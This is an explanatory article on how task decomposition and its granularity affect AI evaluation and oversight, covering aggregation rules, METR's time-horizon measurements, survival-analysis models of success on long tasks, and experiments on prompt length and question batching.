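# Task Decomposition and Its Granularity in AI Evaluation and Oversight

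## What can be split: the work, the score or the judgement

Task decomposition means cutting a piece of work into smaller pieces that someone can hand out, carry out or check separately. People who evaluate an AI system must decide whether to set it whole jobs or parts of jobs, and whether to count a half-finished job as half a success or as a failure. People who oversee AI systems must decide whether to give a long report or a large change to a program to one reader or divide it among several. Depending on these choices, the same system, and sometimes the same piece of finished work, can be rated nearly competent or nearly useless.

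### Tasks, steps and the systems involved

A *task* is one job with a stated starting point and a stated test of success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word in roughly this way. A *subtask* is a part of a task that someone can assign, do or score on its own. *Granularity* is the size of the pieces, with coarse meaning a few large ones and fine meaning many small ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) measures granularity by *m*, the number of steps in each subtask. For a job of *s* steps, *m* = *s* means that a single call to a model does everything, and *m* = 1 means one call per step.

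A *step* is the smallest part that a given study counts, and studies count very different things, so an error rate "per step" means little until one knows what the study counted. For Meyerson and colleagues, a step is moving one disk in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. For Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, it is one check on a finished document, such as whether the title of a slide is in dark orange. Written reasoning has no given boundaries between steps. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, covers one method that scores every token (a word or fragment of a word), others that merge neighbouring steps, and another that divides the text according to the model's own confidence.

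Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an *AI agent* as a system that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings (for example, by creating files or using websites) with little or no human oversight. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a network of governments), uses "evaluation" for what others call a benchmark, as it notes in a footnote. A *language model used as a judge* grades another system's output in place of a human. Developers train a *reward model* to score another model's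 output, and use the scores to train that model or to choose among its answers.

### One bug, three ways to split it

Anthropic's guide outlines a test in which an agent must fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password empty. If the agent must also write the changelog entry and user guide paragraph that usually follow a fix, the task is an ordinary afternoon's work for a programmer. One could split the work, the score or the judgement separately.

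**Splitting the work.** One model call diagnoses the bug from the report, a second uses the diagnosis to write the repair, and a third writes the documentation. It matters who chooses these subtasks. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), another survey, distinguishes subtasks set by human designers from subtasks that a language model helps to produce. Designers can build in a check for a weakness they know about, but a fixed list can't adapt to the particular input. A designer who writes "look in the login handler" has also done part of the job. Meyerson and colleagues openly accepted this. They put the overall strategy for the puzzle into every prompt, so their experiment measures how well models execute a plan, not whether they could have found one.

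There is no single correct depth at which to stop splitting a task. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that one component may directly solve a task that another needs several operations to complete. Goals that are too coarse overwhelm the controller that has to act on them, while goals that are too fine add coordination work.

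**Splitting the score.** The agent does the whole job alone, and the evaluator then checks parts of the result separately, such as whether the page refuses an empty password, whether it refuses a request with no password field, and whether the security log records the blocked attempt. Anthropic recommends *partial credit*, which counts completed parts even when the whole task fails, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at once. It also warns against scoring the steps the agent took. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee, and a check that demands certain actions in a certain order would penalise a repair that works but was done differently.

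**Splitting the judgement.** One senior engineer can judge the repair and the documentation together, or three reviewers can separately judge the security, the code style and the prose. Language models acting as judges usually use a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall score, from analytic ones, which score each criterion separately. Its software makes a separate model call for each criterion and each judge, so three judges and eight criteria take 24 calls. This is meant to stop a good impression on one criterion from raising the marks for the others (the halo effect). Besides splitting the judgement by criterion, one can split it by material, so that each judge sees only part of the work, as in the factored evaluation experiments in a later section.

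Splitting the work, the score and the judgement affects the evidence in different ways, though the three are easy to confuse because each produces a list of parts with a mark beside each part. Splitting the work produces a different run, and success on the pieces is not yet evidence that the model could have done the job undivided. Splitting the score leaves the run unchanged and changes only what the evaluator counts. Splitting the judgement also leaves the run unchanged, but it can change the verdicts, because a reviewer who sees only the changelog cannot notice that it describes a repair the code doesn't contain. The three choices are independent. For example, an agent can do the whole job in one go and receive eight separate marks, all from a single judge.

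### Supervising outcomes, supervising process

*Outcome supervision* trains or judges a system only by its final result, such as whether the login page now refuses an empty password. *Process supervision* trains or judges it by the steps it took, such as whether the diagnosis was right and whether the repair followed from it. In Liu and colleagues' notation, an outcome reward model gives one score to a complete response, while a process reward model scores each step given the problem and the previous steps.

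*Factored cognition* means solving a hard problem by dividing it among workers who each see only a small part. Ought, the research organisation that developed the idea, introduces it on its project page, *Factored Cognition*, with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each and can delegate in turn. Ought asks what such a tree of people could and could not work out. It ties this to process supervision, on the grounds that breaking a language model's reasoning into small, mostly independent tasks would make it explicit enough for people to supervise.

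### Putting the parts back together

An *aggregation rule* combines the marks for the parts into a result for the whole. Four such rules are common.

- An average adds up the marks and divides by the number of parts.
- A weighted average lets some parts count for more. Rao and Callison-Burch multiply each mark by its weight, add up the products and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Criteria with negative weights act as penalties, and the formula keeps the result between 0 and 1.
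- All-must-pass gives 1 if every part succeeds and 0 otherwise. The result is a *whole-task score*.
- The weakest-link rule does the same for judgements: the whole fails if a judge finds any one part invalid.

(When several judges mark the *same* part, one needs a further rule to combine them. Rao and Callison-Burch offer majority vote, weighted vote, unanimity, and a rule under which a single vote is enough.)

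Even an "average" score is ambiguous unless it is clear whether the average is over steps or checkpoints. Gill and colleagues divide each of their 110 web-and-office tasks into checkpoints, and each checkpoint into evaluation steps, with about six checkpoints and 25 steps in a typical task. If checkpoint *j* contains S*ⱼ* steps and the agent gets k*ⱼ* of them right, the score can be the sum of all the k*ⱼ* divided by the sum of all the S*ⱼ*, or the average of the fractions k*ⱼ*/S*ⱼ*. Dividing the totals gives more weight to checkpoints with many steps. On the same runs of the best agent in their study, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7, dividing the totals gives 64.7% and averaging the fractions gives 70.0%. Counting only checkpoints with no failed steps gives 35.4%, and counting only tasks with no failed steps (all-must-pass) gives 2.7%, or three of the 110 tasks.

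The rule can also change which of two runs looks better. In an invented example, two runs attempt to fix the login bug, and each is graded on six checks of the repair and two of the documentation. Run A gets the repair entirely right and writes the changelog entry but omits the user guide. Run B writes both documents, and its repair rejects empty passwords but still lets in a request with no password field. Each run passes seven of the eight checks.

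| Aggregation rule | Run A (guide missing) | Run B (hole still open) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight checks must pass | 0% | 0% |
| Share of checks passed | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the two subtasks' fractions | 75% | 92% |
| Weighted average, the two password checks counting triple | 92% | 75% |
| Zero if either password check fails, otherwise the average of the other six | 83% | 0% |

Averaging over subtasks puts the insecure program ahead, because a failed documentation check loses half of a subtask's score and a failed repair check loses only a sixth. No one would choose that weighting on purpose, but it results from a tidy-looking division into "repair" and "documentation".

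The last row is a hybrid called gate-then-average. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, uses it. The designers mark some parts as critical. If a critical part fails, a zero is passed up the tree, and the other parts contribute their average only if all the critical ones succeed. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, rejects this rule for its own tasks because it often gave no credit for real progress, as might happen when an agent adds the right circle to a diagram but puts it in the wrong place. Its replacement formula still gives the critical parts importance but awards proportional credit. I don't think either choice is a mistake, because the value of partial success depends on the task. A half-corrected diagram saves its owner some work, but a login page with one remaining security hole is still open to anyone who finds it.

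### Ten steps at 95% and at 99%

Suppose that repairing and documenting the bug takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of getting the whole job right is *p*¹⁰. One model has *p* = 0.95 and a newer one has *p* = 0.99.

| What the evaluator scores | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
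| Two subtasks of five steps, each all-must-pass | 77% | 95% | 18 points |
| The whole task | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The models are the same in every row, but someone reading the top row would probably call the upgrade marginal, while someone reading the bottom row would call it a breakthrough. Counting failures instead of successes removes much of this disagreement. The failure rate falls by a factor of five per step (from 5% to 1%) and by a factor of about four for the whole task (from 40% to just under 10%).

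Anthropic applies the same multiplication to repeated attempts at one task, where an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. It also applies to judges. If ten reviewers each check one part, each wrongly rejects 5% of sound parts, and their mistakes are independent, the weakest-link rule rejects about 40% of flawless work.

The arithmetic behind the 60% is exact, but it rests on assumptions that often don't hold in real work. The same assumptions matter for estimates of an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate.

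The example assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. If the older model handles 95% of jobs perfectly and fails every step of the other 5%, its score per step is still 95%, but so is its whole-task score. Dependence can also have the opposite effect. Meyerson and colleagues argue that a model's output becomes less reliable within one long call as its earlier text accumulates. If so, a success rate measured on early steps would overstate the rate on later ones.

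It also assumes that the steps are equally hard. Nine steps that never fail and one that fails half the time have an average success rate of 95%, but the whole task succeeds 50% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found a mild case of this even in a puzzle where every step looks alike. They had a model answer each step repeatedly until one answer led by three votes, and one step needed 18 rounds.

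The example also assumes that the model can't recover from errors, so a wrong diagnosis in step two makes the whole job fail. But a programmer who sees the tests fail goes back and tries again. If the older model caught and repaired half of its errors, its effective success rate per step would be 97.5%, and it would finish 78% of jobs.

Finally, every step has to be necessary. If the job still counted as done with any one of the ten steps missing, the older model would succeed 91% of the time and the newer one more than 99%, and the 30-point gap would shrink to about 8 points. Whoever wanted the bug fixed has to decide whether a forgotten paragraph in the user guide makes the job a failure, since measuring the model can't settle that.

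## Mathematical models of success over many steps

The ten-step example assumed that someone could count the steps. Real jobs rarely have numbered steps, and two programmers would probably disagree about how many a login repair takes. Researchers studying how success depends on a job's length therefore measure length by the time a person needs to do the job. Most of the models below treat each minute of human work as a step, whatever happens in that minute.

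### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

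METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its estimates, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. It then runs each agent six times on every task, and a program scores the result. Finally it fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time, the fitted chance of success is

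*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The curve crosses 50% at *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. With β = 1, the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be half an hour.

The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so the 80% horizon is not measured separately. In a METR note of January 2026, one of the paper's main authors points out that, as a result, an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

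METR also restricts what counts as one task. It must be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that no one can trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few specific items is also a short task repeated, since many people or model calls could search at once. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Without this restriction, the horizon would depend on how problems were grouped into tasks. An agent that solves 99% of one-hour problems would almost certainly fail a "task" that required it to solve 1,000 of them without a single failure. The drawback is that METR's suite contains, by design, jobs that are hard to divide,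 and a later section discusses how closely real projects resemble them.

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard enough tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long they would take humans. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

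That warning applies to the old task suite. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks, where they had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

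The trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The choice of tasks affects both. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

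A minute of human work may also not represent the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

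### The same risk in every minute

An agent may manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, even though the longer task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) addresses this with the simplest model in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The paper proposes that an agent's *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far, is the same in every minute of human working time.

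The rest follows by algebra. To finish a task of length *a* + *b*, the agent has to get through the first part and then the second, and with a constant hazard its chances in the second part do not depend on how far it has come. So *S*(*a* + *b*) = *S*(*a*) × *S*(*b*). If the two parts are equally long, *S*(2*t*) = *S*(*t*)², which means that doubling the length squares the success probability. The only steadily falling curves that behave like this are exponentials, and writing *h* for the 50% horizon gives

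*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. In Ord's example, an agent that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving 2^(−*T*/*h*) = *p* gives the horizon *T* for any other success rate *p*, with *T*/*h* = ln *p* / ln 0.5. For 80% this ratio is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

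Under this model, granularity also doesn't affect the predicted chance of success. For an agent with a one-hour half-life, an hour's work can be treated as one task with a 50% chance of success, as six ten-minute subtasks at 89% each, or as a 20-minute subtask at 79% followed by forty one-minute subtasks at 98.9% each. Multiplying the probabilities gives 50% for both sets of subtasks. If agents behaved this way, evaluators could measure success on short subtasks, which takes fewer resources, and calculate the chance of success on longer tasks.

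Ord's evidence was that exponential curves, which have one adjustable parameter, fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own two-parameter curves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, while an exponential curve implies 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. This is a weak test because METR had read both horizons off one fitted logistic curve. GPT-5 fits less well, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, according to METR's report as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

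Ord cautiously inferred from the fit that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the task, and that the agents may be poor at recovering from mistakes. Holmes and Schmitt (2026) later tested the exponential outside METR's suite in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, using 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from an online collection of computational mathematics. They grouped the problems by the times of the fastest human solvers and found moderate support for an exponential decline in success, with a median R² of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect fit) across the 22 best-covered systems. But they note that these problems often reward a single correct mathematical reduction rather than a long derivation without errors. An exponential can apparently fit well even where it is doubtful that success depends on completing many subtasks.

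The humans in METR's data did not follow the exponential even roughly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant hazard would leave 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that halves the rate at each doubling instead of squaring it, so the gap is larger than he made it.)

### A hazard that seems to fall

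In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the next simplest model in survival analysis, the Weibull curve:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale, and the shape parameter κ lets the hazard change over time. When κ = 1, the curve is Ord's exponential. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer something has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment. At κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour.

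Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model and for humans. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their κ did not move toward the human value. He interpreted the gap between humans and models as a sign that people are better at catching their own errors, and that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. He also warned that task length and difficulty are nearly indistinguishable in these data.

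In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents probably do not have a half-life, and that their hazard rates fall as a task goes on. He was persuaded because every model's κ was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. If so, agents should do better than his earlier model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

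Hamilton's own comparison was less decisive about which curve to use. The Weibull fitted better for seven language models and METR's logistic for another seven. In the middle of the range the choice barely matters, but it matters a great deal at the ends. Take three curves with the same 50% horizon of ten hours:

| Curve | Success on 40-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6% | 3 h 13 min | 9 minutes |
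| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 20% | 1 h 31 min | 31 seconds |
| Logistic, as steep as the Weibull at 50% | 24% | 1 h 53 min | 2 min 24 s |

An evaluator with a few hundred tasks would struggle to tell the last two rows apart at 80%, yet their horizons differ by a factor of almost five at 99%. Ord reports that the factor at 99% is 20 in the fits to METR's data, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". More data of the present kind would not easily reduce this uncertainty. The METR note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If 2% were broken, every model would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero.

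### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

A κ below 1 does not establish that the hazard falls during a task, because METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths and does not track the hazard within a task. For example, suppose that tasks of every length come in two equally common kinds. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of one kind and a 10% chance for the other. The hazard is then constant within every task.

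| Human time | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All tasks | 50% | 41% | 33% |
| A single constant hazard with the same one-hour result | 50% | 25% | 6% |

In the third row, the risk of failure falls over time because the agent fails the hard tasks early, and nine out of ten successes at one hour are already on easy tasks. Someone who took the row for a single process would calculate a 50% risk of failure in the first hour, 18% in the second and about 11% per hour after that, and the agent would seem to become more reliable as it worked. A Weibull curve drawn through the one-hour and four-hour results has κ = 0.34, which is close to what Hamilton found for humans.

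Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, which says that averaging exponential curves with different rates would make the hazard appear to decline. He made the same point about the human curve, which pools people of different ability. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved theorems that formalize the remark, using results long known in demography and survival analysis. Statisticians call the hidden difference between cases *frailty*. Here, it is the difference in how hard tasks of the same length are for the agent.

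Zhao proves that METR's logistic curve, whenever β is at most 1, is exactly an average of constant-hazard curves, so a larger task suite could not detect a deviation from such an average. The same holds for Weibull curves with κ at most 1. Tasks with rising hazards can produce the same curve too, if they differ enough in difficulty. If every task has a Weibull hazard of shape *k* and only the difficulty varies, a logistic curve with steepness β is compatible with any *k* of at least β. A fitted Weibull shape κ likewise shows only that *k* is at least κ. Hamilton's κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within tasks.

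If β is above 1, no mixture of constant hazards can produce the success curve, and within Zhao's model the hazard has to rise within tasks. The value of β is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, but the estimate of β depends on how one fits the curve. METR's two published horizons for GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.8, while Zhao's fit to METR's older release of run data, with different weights, gives 1.11.

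### What repeated runs add

The mixture and the single hazard differ in the results they predict for repeated attempts at the same task. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every one-hour task and tried each task six times, it would succeed every time on under 2% of tasks and fail every time on another 2%. In the invented example, each of these outcomes would occur on about 27% of tasks.

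METR's data look much more like the mixture. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task, and a second attempt would often have the same result as the first.

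Repeated runs can also show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. In the example, the chance that two runs at a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², or 41%, which is also the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rose during each task, the second hour of a two-hour task would be riskier than the first, so two short runs would both succeed more often than one long run would. If the hazard fell, they would both succeed less often.

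In Zhao's general formula, the chance of two successes at length *t* equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. A logistic curve with β = 0.8 is compatible with a falling hazard (*k* = 0.8), a constant one (*k* = 1) and a steeply rising one (*k* = 2). At the 50% horizon, two runs both succeed 33% of the time if *k* = 0.8, 36% if *k* = 1 and 43% if *k* = 2. The single-run curve is the same in all three cases, so only the results of paired runs can distinguish them.

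When Zhao applied this to METR's public data, none of the main analyses gave a confidence interval for *k* that lay entirely below 1. They therefore gave no support for falling hazards, though this is not evidence against them. Models with horizons of at least 100 minutes showed some evidence of rising hazards. In the older data release, all five such models had intervals entirely above 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, three of five did. This result is fragile, because none of the ten models had an interval entirely above 1 when the analysis of the newer release included only tasks that METR had timed people on.

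The formula requires repeated runs of a task to be independent once the task is fixed. If six runs start together and a server fails, all six fail, and the task looks impossible even though the server caused the failures. Such shared accidents push the estimate of *k* upwards. Comparing runs from different batches guards against this error. Zhao found no clear sign of shared accidents in METR's data, but the test for them had little statistical power. The formula also requires the spread of difficulty to be the same for short and long tasks.

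### The prefix assumption

The comparison of two one-hour runs with one two-hour run is also weak because it treats the first hour of a two-hour task as if it were a one-hour task. This *prefix assumption*, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be as a separate short task, may well be false. A two-hour programming task might come with a larger codebase and a longer description, and an agent has to cope with both from the start.

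Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its runs at a one-hour task and 50% of its runs at a two-hour version. The first hour of the long version may be as easy as the short task, so that the agent gets through it 80% of the time but then gets through the second hour only 62.5% of the time. In that case, the hazard rises during the task. Alternatively, the long version may be harder throughout, so that the agent gets through each hour about 71% of the time. The hazard is then constant within each task but higher in longer tasks. Both explanations give the same chance of success per run, so success statistics from repeated runs can't distinguish them.

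Zhao proves that this is a general problem. If success falls as tasks get longer, one can always fit a single declining curve to the final results and treat every short task as the beginning of a longer one, whatever happened early in the long runs. The final results contradict this prefix assumption only in special cases, such as when agents do better on the longer version. So an estimate of *k* above 1 may mean that errors build up as the agent works, or that the difficulty of tasks grows faster than the time people need for them.

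An evaluator could tell these apart by looking at a fixed point in the run. In the example, the evaluator would check whether 80% or 71% of the long runs are still correct after the first hour. Short and long tasks must have comparable openings for this to work, and the cleanest design gives the agent the same task at two lengths. Zhao did this with chains of arithmetic, and the assumption failed, as the next section describes.

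### Whether to retry, split or give up

METR's data do not fit a model in which equally hard tasks share one constant hazard, because so many tasks are always or never solved. Multiplying average success rates is therefore unreliable unless the difficulty of each hour of a long task is independent of the others. Zhao's proofs show that no fit to the horizon curve alone, however good, can establish that hazards fall during a task.

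For someone with a job to hand out, the cause of failure matters more than the shape of the curve. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance on one-hour tasks. It may be that every task is a coin toss, or that half are easy and half are hard as before. The owner can run the whole task again if it fails, or split it into six ten-minute parts, check each part and rerun it once if it is wrong. With constant hazards, the chances are:

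| What the owner does | All tasks equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 50% |
| A second attempt at the whole task if the first fails | 75% | 59% |
| Six parts, each checked and rerun once if wrong | 93% | 76% |

If the first attempt at the whole task fails, the second succeeds half the time when all tasks are equally hard, but only 18% of the time in the mixture, because a failed task is probably a hard one. Splitting the task helps in both cases, and all of the benefit comes from the checks. Without them, splitting it into six parts would still give a 50% success rate.

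These figures assume that someone can recognise a wrong part after ten minutes, that finding where to split the task takes no effort, and that a ten-minute part is exactly as hard alone as it was inside the hour. If early steps are harder when they belong to a long task, splitting would help more than the table shows. If the agent needs what it learned in earlier parts and doesn't get it, splitting would help less and could even do harm.

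## Experiments that change how much a model is given at once

Several experiments test the prefix assumption, or a similar one, by keeping part of a job the same and changing how much other work comes with it.

### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao's test uses chains of arithmetic. The model gets a starting number *x*₀ and two lists of coefficients, *a* and *b*, and has to compute *x*₁ = *a*₁*x*₀ + *b*₁, then *x*₂ = *a*₂*x*₁ + *b*₂, and so on. Each calculation is a step, and every result is a single digit, so no step is difficult. Each 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task.

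Zhao generated 100 problems and ran Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, eight times on each version of each problem. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. Under the prefix assumption, the two figures should differ only by chance.

Two more experiments with the same model and fresh problems gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 points. The fourth experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It hardly ever failed in the first 24 steps, so Zhao compared its first 48 steps in tasks of 48 and 96 steps. The gap was 31.5 points. In 69 of the 800 longest runs the model gave no readable answer, but counting all of them as correct would still leave a gap of at least 22.8 points.

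Doubling the task lengthens both the lists in the prompt and the answer the model has to write. To separate these effects, Zhao gave the model 48-entry lists and asked for only the first 24 values. With Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points, and asking for more values lowered it by 1.3, which is within the margin of error. The total drop was 9.5 points because a sentence added to the prompt to tell the model where to stop seemed to help slightly. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered the score by 16.9 points and asking for more values lowered it by 11.4. So on both models, the largest part of the effect came from list entries that the first steps didn't use. For Qwen3-8B, these entries added only 144 tokens, far less than the inputs researchers usually use to study long-context problems. The longer lists also led the model to write 1.4 times as much, so the experiment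 doesn't show whether it looked up the wrong entries or made mistakes in its longer reasoning.

Splitting these chains would probably help even if nobody checked the halves. Zhao's comparison of the first and second halves of the long task implies that at most 22% of runs in the first experiment got all 48 steps right. In the third experiment, Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct *x*₂₄, and the failure rate fell back to that of a short task. If the second half succeeded as often as the first half did alone, two separate calls would complete the chain about 76% of the time (0.87 × 0.87). The first call would only have to pass on *x*₂₄, which would be correct whenever that call succeeded.

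The experiment tested only one kind of arithmetic on two fairly small models, neither working as an agent. But it shows that the prefix assumption can fail badly on tasks designed to satisfy it.

### Ten questions in one prompt

Long lists of coefficients are specific to Zhao's task, but Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found a similar loss with unrelated questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly in all three separate attempts. They then joined 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions, unchanged, into one prompt and graded each answer separately. They used new attempts at the single questions as the baseline, so lucky guesses in the first three attempts do not alone explain the loss.

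On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 points lower when ten questions shared a prompt. All seven open models also lost accuracy. Each question was scored separately, so the drop does not reflect the lower chance of getting all ten right. The models also did not run out of space, since most responses took up less than a quarter of the text a model could handle.

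What did change was the amount of reasoning. Li and colleagues labelled the questions so that they could find the part of the reasoning that dealt with each one. If *T*(*k*) is the number of reasoning tokens a question gets when *k* questions share the prompt, their measurements roughly follow a power law:

*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) ≈ *k*^*m*

The median exponent *m* across models and datasets was −0.54. With that exponent, each question gets 55% of the reasoning it would get alone when the prompt contains three questions, and 29% when it contains ten. The total still grows, reaching almost three times the single-question amount at ten questions. The exponents ranged from −0.88 to −0.04, and Li and colleagues could measure them only on the open models.

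Batching shortened the reasoning on long and short questions by about the same share, but models were much more likely to get a question wrong if it needed long reasoning when asked alone. Li and colleagues call these questions *fragile*, and suggest that models reason for longer than necessary about the others and so can lose some of that reasoning without harm. When they forced the reasoning to stop early, accuracy fell most on the same fragile questions, which supports this explanation. Batching did not lower accuracy on two sets of questions that need little reasoning, so someone who tested it only on general knowledge questions would conclude that it does no harm.

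Fragility belongs to the pairing of a question with a model. The questions on which a model lost accuracy were largely the same at different prompt sizes (a correlation of 0.81), but different models mostly had trouble with different questions (0.24). Li and colleagues used this to put robust questions into large batches and fragile ones into small batches or on their own. Averaged over seven of their eight datasets, this saved 43% of the tokens without loss of accuracy. (On the eighth, a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly every question had to stay on its own.)

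The loss of accuracy can be small for a strong model. When Li and colleagues put the GPQA-Diamond questions into random groups of six, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.7% on the full set, which includes questions it did not always get right. The loss also depends on training. Reasoning per question shrank at similar rates across three successive training stages of one open model, OLMo 3 7B, but the version after the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lost much less accuracy for the same reduction.

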